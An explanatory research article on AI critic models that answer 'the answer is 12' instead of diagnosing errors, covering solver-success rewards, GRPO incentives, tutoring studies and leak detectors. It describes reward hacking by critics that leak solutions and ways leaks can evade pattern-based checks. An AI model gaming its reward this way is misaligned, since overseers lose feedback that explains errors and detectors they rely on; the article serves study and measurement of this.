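# Critics that hand over solutions instead of diagnosing errors

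## What is the difference between diagnosing an error and handing over the solution?

A critic model is a language model that reads another model's work and writes feedback on it. Researchers train critics to help models correct their output and to help people oversee systems whose work they would struggle to check alone. Feedback is hard to grade directly because there are many good ways to describe the same mistake. Researchers often have a model revise the work after reading the feedback, then reward the critic if the revision is right. A critic can earn that reward by explaining the mistake, but also by giving the correct solution without saying what was wrong.

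The process involves three roles. The *solver* writes a first attempt at a problem. The *critic* reads the problem and the attempt and writes feedback. The *reviser* reads the feedback and rewrites the attempt. The solver and reviser are often the same model. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this model the generator, while *Critique-RL* (2025) and *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) call it the actor.

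In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an output, and some procedure turns the result into a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely. One complete run, from the problem to the reward, is an episode or rollout. For a critic, an episode consists of a problem, a first attempt, feedback and a revision. The reward depends on the revision and is called a *solver-success reward*. Xie and colleagues, who work on programming problems, set it to 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and to 0 otherwise. They train only the critic with this reward. Their solver and reviser are a single frozen model, meaning that its weights never change. In mathematics, the grader usually compares the final result with a *reference answer*, the known correct answer, which only some critics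 see.

### One bug and seven kinds of feedback

Xie and colleagues include an example in their appendix. Given a string of zeros and ones and a number k, the program must count the substrings (unbroken stretches of the string) that have at most k zeros or at most k ones. One test case in the original exercise, LeetCode's *Count Substrings That Satisfy K-Constraint I*, is the string "10101" with k = 1. Of its 15 substrings, only "1010", "0101" and "10101" contain more than one of each digit, so the correct output is 12.

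Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model for writing code, produced the faulty program. It slides a window along the string to count the substrings with at most k zeros, does the same for the ones, and returns the sum. Both counts, 11 for the zeros and 10 for the ones, are correct. Their sum, 21, is more than the number of substrings in the string, because the five single characters and the four neighbouring pairs meet both conditions and are counted twice. Subtracting these nine substrings once gives 21 − 9 = 12.

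A critic that reads this program could reveal a little or a lot, and the table gives seven possible messages about the same bug. The critic that Xie and colleagues trained advised dropping the approach and checking every substring in nested loops.

| Level of disclosure | What the critic writes | What the reviser still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | The program is wrong. | Find the error, understand it and repair it |
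| Location | The error is in the last line, where the program adds the two counts. | Work out why adding is wrong, then repair it |
| Diagnosis | The two counts overlap. A substring like "10" has at most k zeros and also at most k ones, so the sum includes it twice. | Choose a repair and write it |
| Hint at a method | How would you find the size of the union of two sets that share members? | Connect the principle with the program and apply it |
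| Dictated fix | Add a third window that counts the substrings meeting both conditions, and subtract its result from the sum. | Write the code as described |
| Rewritten program | The complete corrected program | Copy it |
| Final output | For "10101" and k = 1 the output is 12. | Nothing, if the task was to find that number |

A rewritten program might look like this:

```python
def count_valid(s, k):
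    seen = {"0": 0, "1": 0}
    start = total = 0
    for end, digit in enumerate(s):
        seen[digit] += 1
        while min(seen.values()) > k:
            seen[s[start]] -= 1
            start += 1
        total += end - start + 1
    return total
```

The critic's code uses one window and moves the left edge only while the counts of both digits exceed k, like the solution in walkccc.me's *3258. Count Substrings That Satisfy K-Constraint I*. A reviser that copies it will pass every test. But the code never adds two counts, so a reader would have to work out alone what was wrong with the first program. The critic might not know either, since it could have ignored the attempt and solved the problem from scratch.

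*Diagnosis* is feedback that identifies where an error is and what caused it but leaves the repair to the reviser. *Handover* is feedback that does the reviser's work by dictating the fix, rewriting the program or supplying the final output. Feedback that gives only a verdict or a location is neither, because it doesn't supply a solution or explain the error. A critic that never hands over a solution may therefore still be poor at diagnosis.

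Stating the final output can be a leak or ordinary evidence, depending on what the grader checks. If the task is to say how many substrings of "10101" qualify, then "12" is the whole solution, and a critic that states it has made an *answer leak*, the narrowest kind of handover. If the task is to write a program that must pass hidden tests, "12" is the expected result for one input. Any programmer would want to see it in a bug report, and it leaves nearly all the work undone. Xie and colleagues give a failing test's input, expected output and actual output to the model that drafts their first training critiques.

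A correct verdict is a weak sign that a critic has found the error. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people grade critiques from CriticBench, a test that scores critics by whether they correctly call a solution right or wrong. Of all the critiques, 26% had the correct verdict but were of low quality. Tang and colleagues therefore propose judging a critique by the correction it leads to. They acknowledge that a model may write a new solution instead of criticising the old one, and they tuned their prompt and added a check afterwards to limit this. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* adds that even a better final response does not show that the critique caused the improvement.

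### Why the border is disputed

A complete program clearly hands over the solution and a bare verdict clearly does not, but the cases in between are disputed. Suppose the substring program instead shrank its window as soon as the count reached k, when it should wait until the count exceeds k. Any accurate diagnosis of that bug also gives the fix, which is to change one comparison sign. Diagnosing the double count leaves the reviser more to do. "These substrings enter the sum twice" readily suggests "subtract them once", but the program doesn't count the overlap, so the reviser must still write code that does.

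Published definitions differ on what counts as handing over the solution. The narrowest count only stating the answer itself. In one experiment in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the critic drops any listed error whose feedback contains the reference answer, unless the student's own solution already contained it. This rule would remove "12" from feedback on the substring problem but allow the dictated fix. *Feedback Friction* (2025) is similarly permissive. Its prompt requests feedback on which step is wrong and how to reach the correct answer, as long as the feedback does not reveal that answer, so the feedback could give complete instructions for solving the problem and still comply.

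The same gap appears in a widely used scheme for rating tutors. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) has separate scores for whether the tutor recognises the mistake, locates it, reveals the final answer, offers guidance and makes clear what to do next. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) applies these scores to tutors in a programming course, and its desired labels are "no" for revealing the answer and "yes" for the other four. Separating the scores is sensible because finding a mistake and withholding the answer are different abilities. But the dictated fix for the double count, with a clause added to say where the mistake is, would still get full marks unless the rater treats the fix itself as the final answer. It recognises and locates the error, gives correct guidance and makes the next step clear.

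Broader definitions close that gap. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, count it as handover when a tutor provides the solution outright or reduces the remaining work to a triviality. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, includes disclosure of the decisive calculation, and also guidance that narrows the search so much that the learner no longer constructs the key step. Kadir adds that the same text can be a violation in one setting and appropriate in another, and defines five permission levels for a tutor:

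- eliciting the learner's next step
- setting up a subgoal
- stating a concept without applying it
- naming a local procedure
- giving a worked answer, with authorisation

The hint "Subtract the substrings that meet both conditions" names the procedure for one step and leaves the learner to carry it out. To give this hint, a tutor must be allowed to name procedures, not just to elicit the next step from the learner.

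The broad definitions seem closer to what matters, since a reviser given a full recipe has little more to work out than one given the code. They are harder to apply, though, because a step that is trivial for one reviser can be a serious obstacle for another. *Seq@K* (2026) shows that models can differ widely even in how much they gain from being told only that an attempt failed. On two sets of programming problems, Sonnet 4.6 did 17 to 26 percentage points better with five sequential attempts and this feedback than with five independent attempts. The same feedback changed the results of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. A strong reviser can run its code and find the cause by itself, so an exact diagnosis of the double count probably amounts to giving it the fix.

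In *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices*, Xiao, Hou and Stamper (2024) gave twelve beginners four levels of hints: where to focus, what to do next, example code for a similar step, and the exact code for the step itself. General hints in plain language were often not enough. When experts had rated the hints appropriate, students made the correct change after seeing the example code in 59% of cases, and in five more cases only after seeing the exact code. Allowing only general hints would have left many of these students stuck.

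Asking experienced teachers doesn't settle the question either. Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues (2024) note in *Howzat?* that finding the right level of hint is typically harder than giving the solution. They had 44 Java educators compare hints for stuck beginners, and length and reading level mattered more in the rankings than several of the teaching qualities one might have expected to matter most.

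A sample dialogue in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is in practice to separate diagnosing an error from handing over the solution. The paper presents it as a good example, in which the tutor guides the student without directly giving the answer. In the problem, someone pressed the square-root key instead of the squaring key and got 9. After the student works out that 9² is 81, the tutor says the correct answer would have been 81, adds "we're not giving the answer away", and then asks for the answer. The student repeats the tutor's answer, which is also wrong, because 81 is the number the person typed in and its square is 6,561.

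### Critics and tutors

Much of the evidence about handover comes from tutoring models. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor in conversations of up to 16 turns with a simulated student, played by a frozen language model. The student then attempted the same problem eight times with the conversation still in view, and the share of correct attempts was part of the tutor's reward. This is equivalent to a solver-success reward, with the tutor as the critic and the student as the reviser. One model writes text, a frozen model reads it and tries the problem, and the first model is rewarded when the second succeeds.

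Tutoring researchers have a particular reason to measure handover, because telling students the answer defeats the purpose of teaching them. Macina and colleagues use an older term for the problem, the *assistance dilemma*. A student who gets too little help struggles, while one who gets too much learns nothing because the tutor does the work. Xie and colleagues don't face this dilemma, because their goal is a correct program. They evaluate their critic by how often the revised programs pass the tests and by how well it distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones. Users of that system may want a message that gives them the fix.

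A critic also usually has to put everything useful into one message, while a tutor can ask a question, wait, and adjust to the reply. Macina and colleagues allow dialogues of up to 22 turns. The extra turns give a tutor more chances to withhold the answer, but also more ways to give it away. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors with a weak penalty for giving away the answer sometimes did so in fragments, with questions such as "2+3=?". The share of dialogues that hand over the solution at some point is therefore not directly comparable with the share of single critiques that do.

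*StudentSim* (2026) describes a case in between. A chess tutor writes guidance, and a simulated student reads it and revises its move. In one version, the tutor's reward is the quality of the revised move. The exchange resembles critique and revision, although its purpose is to teach.

The difference in purpose matters less than it first appears, because the simulated students in these experiments have fixed weights and so do not learn in the ordinary sense. Macina and colleagues explain that what such a student "knows" after a lesson is whatever the text of the dialogue enables it to do. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their tutor with real students, and that real learning would show in a delayed test on transfer to other problems. This seriously limits claims about children in classrooms but limits claims about critics much less, since a critic's usual reader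 is also a model with fixed weights responding to a piece of text.

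## Why does rewarding the solver's success favour giving the answer?

A solver-success reward pays the critic for the reviser's result, so the best critique is the one that most often leads to a correct revision. Xie and colleagues give a precise version of this goal for their method, CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning). Let z be a problem together with a first attempt at it, and let c be a critique. The critic writes c with probability Q(c | z), which training can change. The frozen reviser reads c and then produces a correct solution with some probability, S(c, z). Grouping the terms of the objective by critique gives:

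J = E[ Σ Q(c | z) · S(c, z) ]

The sum runs over every critique the critic might write, and E is the average over problems and first attempts. Q is how likely the critic is to write a given critique, and S is how often that critique leads to a correct revision. The formula doesn't depend on whether the critique explains the error. If an exact diagnosis and a bare "the answer is 12" each lead to a correct revision nine times in ten, they receive the same reward, but the bare answer receives more if it works every time.

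The full training formula also includes a small penalty, with a weight of 0.001, for drifting from the model the critic started as. This discourages text that the starting model would have been unlikely to write, but it doesn't distinguish between a leak and a diagnosis that the starting model was equally likely to write.

### Scoring eight critiques against one another

The critic cannot calculate S, so training has to estimate it by trial. Xie and colleagues use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

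1. The critic writes several critiques of the same attempt. In CTRL there are eight.
2. The reviser writes one revision for each critique.
3. The grader gives each revision a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each critique a score, called its *advantage*.
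5. The algorithm adjusts the critic's weights to make critiques with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of one wrong attempt at a maths problem. Two state the correct answer, and both lead to correct revisions. The other six diagnose the error, and two of them lead to correct revisions. The four critiques that lead to correct revisions each earn a reward of 1 and the other four earn 0, so the average is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the average, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each success therefore scores (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failure scores −1.

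| What the critique does | Critiques | Correct revisions | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| Diagnoses the error | 6 | 2 | (2 − 4) / 6 = −1/3 |

Two of the diagnoses get the same score as the critiques that leak the answer. The other four bring the average score for diagnoses below zero, even if they were accurate and the reviser failed to act on them. The update therefore makes the critic more likely to state the answer and, on balance, less likely to diagnose errors.

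The push towards leaking is strongest on problems where diagnosis helps least. If all six diagnoses had failed, each leak would have had an advantage of about +1.73 and each diagnosis about −0.58. If all six had succeeded, every reward would have been the same, so every advantage would have been zero and the critic would have learned nothing from the group.

GRPO also gives a single score to the whole critique, so a careful explanation and the final answer get equal credit when they appear together, even if the reviser used only the answer. Xie and colleagues had first tried training a second network to predict how good a critique is, but its predictions were unstable, which they attribute to the difficulty of working out which parts of a critique earned the reward.

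A group of critiques can favour leaking only if at least one of them leaks. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models as teachers without training them for the role, and told them to diagnose errors and not give the final answer. A judge model found leaks in no more than 5% of the replies. If 5% of a critic's messages leaked, about a third of groups of eight would contain at least one leak (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). CTRL's training set has 18,820 problems with four first attempts each, or about 75,000 groups in one pass, so at that rate about 25,000 groups could reinforce leaking.

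### When stating the answer pays

In the group of eight, the critic knew the answer and the reviser always copied it. Neither is guaranteed. Let k be the probability that the answer the critic states is correct, u the probability that the reviser copies a stated answer, and d the probability of a correct revision after a diagnosis. A leak then succeeds with probability k × u, and the reward favours leaking when

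k × u > d

The table applies this condition to three critics, using the success rate after diagnosis from the group of eight, d = 1/3.

| Critic | Success of leaking if the reviser always copies | Success if it copies 80% of the time | Copying rate above which leaking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the reference answer | 100% | 80% | 33% |
| Can solve the problem 40% of the time | 40% | 32% | 83% |
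| Can solve the problem 5% of the time | 5% | 4% | None |

A critic that sees the reference answer does better by leaking it unless the reviser ignores it most of the time. For the critic that solves 40% of problems, leaking and diagnosing do about equally well, so a modest change in the reviser's behaviour can make either one better. The critic that solves 5% does better by diagnosing if it can, but a critic that weak may not understand the errors either. If its diagnoses led to a correct revision only 2% of the time, leaking would do better once the reviser copied more than 40% of stated answers.

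The condition assumes that k, u and d are the same for every problem, that d is also the same for every critic, and that a critique either leaks the answer or diagnoses the error. It also counts a revision as wrong whenever the reviser rejects the stated answer, although the reviser might then solve the problem by itself.

The assumption that all problems are alike probably matters most. Suppose the critic with a 40% success rate always solves 40% of the problems and never the rest. If it can tell which are which, it can state the answer to the first kind and diagnose the second. The solver's success rate is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 60%, compared with 40% if the critic always leaks and 33% if it always diagnoses. By the same reasoning, even the critic that solves 5% gains by leaking on those problems, so a low average solving rate limits how often leaking helps but doesn't remove the incentive.

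A critic can diagnose the error and still add the answer, which will usually raise the solver's chance of success and carries no penalty for the critic. But seeing the reference answer can also improve the diagnosis. When Cupiał and colleagues showed teachers the answers to a set of language puzzles, the students' success rate after up to ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. The benefit was much smaller on olympiad mathematics. Part of the gain on the puzzles may have come from teachers leaking the answer, since a student could receive up to nine replies, but a teacher that knows the answer should also find it easier to see where the student went wrong.

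### How much CTRL's critic had to gain

For a programming task with hidden tests, k is the chance that the critic can write a correct program, which is harder than stating a number. CTRL's critic and reviser both start from Qwen2.5-Coder, and the critic has access to neither the tests nor a reference solution when it writes its critique. Qwen2.5-Coder solves only 7.88% of CodeContests, a set of difficult competitive programming problems, on its first attempt. A complete program from the critic would therefore rarely be right, especially on a problem that the same model had just failed.

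Xie and colleagues train the critic in two stages. In the first, a model drafts critiques using hints based on how the program performed when run, and the critic learns to imitate these critiques without seeing the hints. In the second, they use GRPO to train the critic on the solver-success reward. The table shows the results on CodeContests after one round of feedback. "Repaired" and "broken" are shares of all problems, so the final score is the initial 7.88% plus the repaired share minus the broken share.

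| Critic | Final score | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After the first stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |

The score rose from 7.88% to 11.76%, a large relative gain, and reached 15.15% after three rounds of feedback. But about two-thirds of the 3.4 percentage points that the reinforcement learning stage added came from breaking fewer correct programs. When a program is already correct, the critic earns the reward by leaving it alone, without diagnosing an error or handing over a solution. GPT-4o's critiques led to slightly more repairs than the trained critic's, but they broke more than twice as many correct programs.

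The repaired programs make up about 5% of those that were wrong at first. The critic could be expected to write a correct program itself at close to that rate, so the condition gives no strong reason to expect complete programs in CTRL's critiques. The critic might still dictate a method, because it can name a suitable algorithm without being able to write the code.

Xie and colleagues found that the trained critic led to larger rewrites. The average similarity between the original and revised programs was 0.313 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.482 when the untrained model criticised its own work. This may not mean that the reward taught the critic to replace solutions instead of correcting them. In the first stage, the hint recommended asking for a fresh start when a program had failed every test, so the critic may have learned to call for rewrites by imitation.

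### Other rewards based on the revision

Before CTRL, *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) trained a small critic to help GPT-3, a frozen model more than 200 times its size. For summaries and plans of everyday tasks, the reward was the overlap in wording between GPT-3's revision and a reference text, so a critic could raise its score by dictating words from the reference. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly kept the critiques in ordinary language, though they saw little sign of drift. Fluent critiques don't rule out handover, since a dictated fix can also be fluent. On a third task, sorting words alphabetically, GPT-3 got 63.7% of lists right at first and 66.1% after the trained critic's feedback. The fixed instruction "Improve the answer" did almost as well, at 65.9%.

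*Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to write reflections on an agent's failed attempts at tasks such as answering questions by searching. The reward was the agent's score on the next attempt minus its score on the previous one. Subtracting the previous score doesn't affect whether leaking the answer or diagnosing the error is rewarded more, because that score is the same for every critique of a given attempt.

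*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to tasks without a single correct answer, such as dialogue and summarisation. In its method, RCO (Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization), the model that wrote the first response revises it five times after reading a critique. A judge model compares each revision with the first response twice, swapping the order to avoid favouring one position. The critique's reward, called *critique utility*, is the share of these ten comparisons that the revisions win, with a tie counting as half a win.

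RCO trains on four critiques of each response. For each one, training pushes the logarithm of the ratio between its new and original probability towards

CU / β − log Z

Here CU is the critique utility, β controls how strongly the reward changes the critic, and Z is the average of exp(CU / β) over the four critiques. Critiques with high utility relative to their group become more likely and the others less likely, much as in GRPO. Again, the reward doesn't depend on how a critique helped. The critic could write a better response itself for the reviser to copy. The judge would only have to prefer that response to the first one, which is often easier to achieve than correctness.

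Yu and colleagues compared RCO with a method that rewards critiques according to how good a model judges the critiques themselves to be. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama critic, 32.3% of revised answers to a set of competition maths problems were correct under RCO, compared with 21.9% under the alternative. Human raters who explained their preferences favoured RCO's critiques for their constructive suggestions and detailed revision steps, while they often found the alternative's more thorough in analysing errors but vaguer about what to do. This fits the argument about incentives, since rewarding the revision led to better repair instructions while rewarding the critique led to more analysis. However, the raters did not count handovers, and a detailed revision step could be anything from a useful pointer to a dictated fix.

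Some later methods add a second reward. *RefCritic* (2025) combines a reward for success after revision with one for correctly judging whether the solution was right, so part of the reward depends on the critique itself. But a critique like "This is wrong, the answer is 12" could earn both rewards, because it gives a correct verdict and also leaks the answer.

### How reliably do revisers use feedback?

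A critic's incentive to leak the answer depends on the reviser copying what it reads, but revisers often ignore some or all of the feedback. In *Seq@K*, a model judged that 44% of 842 revisions addressed all of the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. On two sets of programming problems, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted the same program in 48% of its revisions, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) also found large differences between models and tasks, even when the feedback was exact. Cupiał and colleagues had every model teach every other, and the choice of student explained 77% to 97% of the variation in improvement, compared with 1% to 12% for the choice of teacher.

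Whether feedback changes an answer also depends on how it reaches the reviser. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of organising copies of the same model to solve olympiad problems. In one, a reviewer advised a solver, which was free to keep its answer. In the other, three peers discussed a shared draft and all had to approve it. Useful criticism changed the next answer 33.6% of the time in the first arrangement and 93.5% in the second. In one case from the first arrangement, the reviewer stated a corrected final answer and the system still submitted the old one. Requiring the solver to acknowledge the criticism lowered the first arrangement's rate to 17.5%.

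These results show that u can be well below 1, but they don't measure it, because Yang and colleagues count any change of answer after useful criticism, whether or not the critique stated the correct answer. A reviser that ignores advice will also ignore diagnoses, so low uptake reduces both sides of the condition. In the first arrangement, useful criticism led to a correct answer only 5.1% of the time. CTRL's setup is more direct, since the critique arrives as the user's next message and the reviser must respond to it.

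*Feedback Friction* comes closest to measuring d for a critic that knows the answer. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback with access to the reference answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer in the feedback but left the intermediate steps. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best solvers were still 15 to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback, after up to ten attempts. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the gap was 3 to 8%. A model classified the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made at the end and attributed between 63% and 100% of them, depending on the task, to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback.

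The experiment mainly shows that detailed guidance often fails, which makes d smaller and leaking more attractive by comparison. A model that resists good advice might also resist a stated answer, and on multiple-choice questions the solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong. But the experiment did not test this, because the mask prevented the solvers from simply copying the answer.

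A critic has a large advantage if it knows what the grader will check. On a set of tasks that test the use of specialist knowledge, *Seq@K* compared critics that had seen the grading criteria with critics that had not. With feedback from the informed critics, models went on to meet 73.8% of the criteria they had failed at first. With feedback from the other critics, they met 36.8%, almost the same as the 36.5% they met by making new attempts without feedback. One criterion required a fitness coach to refuse a request explicitly because of the user's gender. A critic would struggle to guess such a criterion from the attempt, but one that has read it can simply repeat it.

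A reviser's reluctance to copy answers may also offer less protection as training goes on, because GRPO reinforces whatever wording leads the reviser to a correct answer. If the reviser ignores "the answer is 12" but accepts "your last step should give 12", the second phrasing will earn more reward and the critic will use it more often.

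## How can one tell that feedback has given the solution away?

A critique that leaks the answer can receive the same solver-success reward as one that explains the error, so finding leaks requires a separate check of the text. A *detector* is a rule or model that classifies each piece of feedback as a leak or not. The *leak rate* is the share classified as leaks, and it depends heavily on what the detector counts as a leak.

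Suppose a solver must count the handshakes when five people each shake hands once with everyone else. The solver multiplies 5 by 4 and answers 20, which counts every handshake twice. The correct answer is 10. The table lists three kinds of detector, from narrowest to broadest, with an error each could make.

| Detector | What it flags | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | The characters "10" | "Step 10 of your solution is unnecessary." | "The answer is ten." |
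| Judge that looks for the answer's value | The final answer in any wording | "Your answer of 10 is correct", about an attempt that was right | "Divide your total by two." |
| Judge that also counts decisive steps | The final answer, the key step, or a method that leaves only arithmetic | "You have counted every handshake twice." | "Two people share each handshake, so what is half of 20?" |

The false alarm in the last row is debatable. It diagnoses the error, but halving the total is the obvious repair, so a strict judge could reasonably call it a handover. The miss in the same row is a leading question that gives away the key step and leaves the student one division. A judge may still take it for good teaching because it asks the student to do something.

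### Matching the answer as text

Some published error rates for string matching come from research on reasoning traces rather than feedback. These traces are the working that some models write before they answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models longer and longer opening portions of a trace and recorded how often those models then solved the problem. A trace that states the answer early could score well just because the weaker model copies that answer, so the researchers needed to find where each trace first gives it.

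Four text patterns can flag feedback that states the answer to a problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. They match the reference answer inside a box, after "therefore", after a phrase such as "the answer is", or standing alone. If the answer is 10, the last pattern doesn't match 210, but it wrongly matches "Step 10". In a test on 100 hand-labelled sentences, 92% of the sentences flagged did state the answer (precision), but the patterns found only 74% of the stated answers (recall). Patterns built from a reference string will miss an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2.

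More elaborate rules don't necessarily solve the problem. Kadir wrote a checker that also looks for intermediate numbers, equations and decisive operations. On 200 invented tutor replies, half of them leaks, it caught 40% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 80% of the harmless replies. Kadir then revised the rules until they made no errors on that set. On 200 new cases that disguised the answer in other ways, the revised checker caught none of the leaks. During training, a critic that learns to avoid a fixed list of patterns can move to wordings the list doesn't cover.

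### Asking a model to judge

String matching works poorly when the answer is a letter, since "A" is also a word. Roytburg and colleagues used a language model, Gemma 4 12B, as the judge for two multiple-choice sets: the science questions of GPQA and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the law school admission test. The model read one sentence with the preceding context and replied with the option that the sentence presented as the answer, or N if there was none. The table compares this judge with the patterns for MATH. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and a perfect detector scores 1.

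| Dataset | Detector | Sentences labelled | Stated answers among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Text patterns | 100 | 29 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Model judge | 37 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| LSAT | Model judge | 68 | 21 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The samples are small. On GPQA, the judge found six of the seven stated answers and raised three false alarms, and one more miss would have cut its recall from 0.86 to 0.71. The judge was also instructed to ignore tentative remarks such as "maybe X". This makes sense for a trace, where a model considers several options before choosing, but in feedback, "C looks more plausible" may be enough to give away the answer. These figures could therefore overstate how well the same judge would do on critiques.

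Kadir uses a broader definition, *pedagogical leakage*, which covers any reply that does the learner's thinking without permission. To detect it, a model judge reads the whole conversation alongside a reference solution. On the new cases where the rules had failed, the judge caught 83% of the leaks and flagged 4% of the harmless replies. On the earlier set, it caught all the leaks but flagged 17% of the harmless replies. Kadir wrote and labelled both sets.

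Kadir measured results with a separate panel of three Gemini models, which agreed much less with other human raters. Three people read 240 tutor outputs, and their majority reached a definite verdict on 236. They called 48 of these leaks, but the panel's majority flagged only five of the 48, along with two of the other 188. The human verdicts were not a firm standard either, because the raters agreed with each other only moderately (0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Still, a model panel with few false alarms can produce a very low leak rate while missing most of what people would object to.

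The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of tutor. The three panel members separately rated the same 480 conversations, in which simulated students tried to extract answers from an unfiltered tutor. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite flagged 275 of them as leaks (57%), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged 41 (9%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 16 (3%). Comparing leak rates from two papers therefore makes little sense unless both used the same judge and the same instructions.

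### Removing the leaks

Another approach is to remove the suspected leaks and check whether a study's conclusion still holds. Roytburg and colleagues ranked twelve reasoning models by how much their traces helped weaker models, then recalculated the ranking using only the parts of each trace that came before the answer appeared. Across the three datasets, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

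Despite that average, one model's ranking changed a lot. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on the LSAT puzzles. Its MATH score dropped from 0.600 to 0.431, while that of second-placed OpenReasoning-32B barely changed. On GPQA, half of the twelve models moved three or more places. Copying may not explain all of this. The discarded portions were also the longer ones, which contain more of the reasoning, and the detectors will have missed some stated answers. Even so, a study that compared only the top few models could have reached a different conclusion after the check.

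Roytburg and colleagues also tested for copying without using a detector. They gave the weaker models traces that ended in wrong answers. If the weaker models had only been copying, the models whose correct traces helped most should have done the most harm with their wrong ones, reversing the ranking. Instead the rankings on correct and wrong traces agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.81, although the weaker models' scores fell by 33 percentage points on average. A similar experiment, with a wrong answer planted in each critique, would estimate how often a reviser copies what it reads. The incentive to leak depends on this quantity, u.

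*Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2026) reports a similar check with human learners. GPT-5 wrote 222 feedback messages on seven multiple-choice biology questions, in six styles, with instructions not to reveal the answer. The researchers read every message and judged that 29 (13%) gave the answer away indirectly. Nine were in a style that lists concrete steps for revising, and nine in a style that covers every logical element of the solution. In one matching question, the feedback explained so many of the pairings that only one option remained. A detector that searches for a stated answer would miss this, because the feedback never names the option.

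In the study, 321 high school students revised their answers after reading the feedback. The plain baseline style had the highest share of correct first revisions, 65.7%, and it still ranked first, with 64.2%, after the researchers removed the messages that leaked the solution. Each of the five other styles did significantly worse than the baseline when all messages were included, but two of those differences were no longer statistically significant after the removal.

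The results also show that feedback can leak the solution without helping students. Removing the leaking messages raised the success rate of one style, which highlights key terms, from 53.0% to 58.2%. Calculations from the published totals suggest that about 51% of the 218 first revisions that followed a leaking message were correct, compared with about 54% of the rest. Leaks may have been more common on harder questions, or students may not have drawn the inference that the researchers drew. A detector that uses only the feedback text measures what a reader could infer from it, so the effect on the reader has to be measured separately.

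In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write hints for a frozen 32-billion-parameter solver, and rewarded it when the solver succeeded, a reward very close to the critic's. The model writes its hints before any attempt, so it is not a critic, but it has the same opportunity to give the answer. The solver got 19.0% of hard problems right at least once in 128 attempts without hints, and 39.2% with them. A detector found the correct answer in 0.44% of the hints, affecting 3% of the problems. Even if the solver had succeeded on every one of those problems only because of the leak, leaks would account for about 3 of the 20 percentage points of improvement.

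This is good evidence that stated answers did not produce the gain, but weaker evidence about critics that see a reference answer. The researchers chose problems that the larger solver had failed 128 times in a row, and the hint writer saw only the problem. It would seldom have been able to find the correct answer, so stating one would have brought little benefit. A detector that searches for the correct answer also misses hints that state a wrong one, so the rate doesn't show how often hints stated any answer. Training also made the hints more concrete and specific to the problem, and a judge that looks for decisive steps might rate such hints differently.

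### An audit of thirteen teachers

Leakage can also undermine studies that measure how well models learn from feedback. If the teacher repeats the reference answer, the student's improvement shows only that it can copy. Earlier work, including Cook and colleagues' *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), gave the teacher privileged information about the task. Cupiał and colleagues used teachers without this information as their standard condition, because smaller models tend to leak what they have seen.

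They then audited their thirteen teachers on olympiad mathematics and the language puzzles. The teachers saw either no reference, the final answer or, in mathematics only, the full solution. A separate model received the solution, the student's answer and the teacher's reply, and was told to return "True" if the teacher had leaked confidential information that trivially helped the student solve the problem. The leak rate was at most 5% in every condition and consistently lower for teachers that had seen no reference. This difference appeared mostly among the smaller models.

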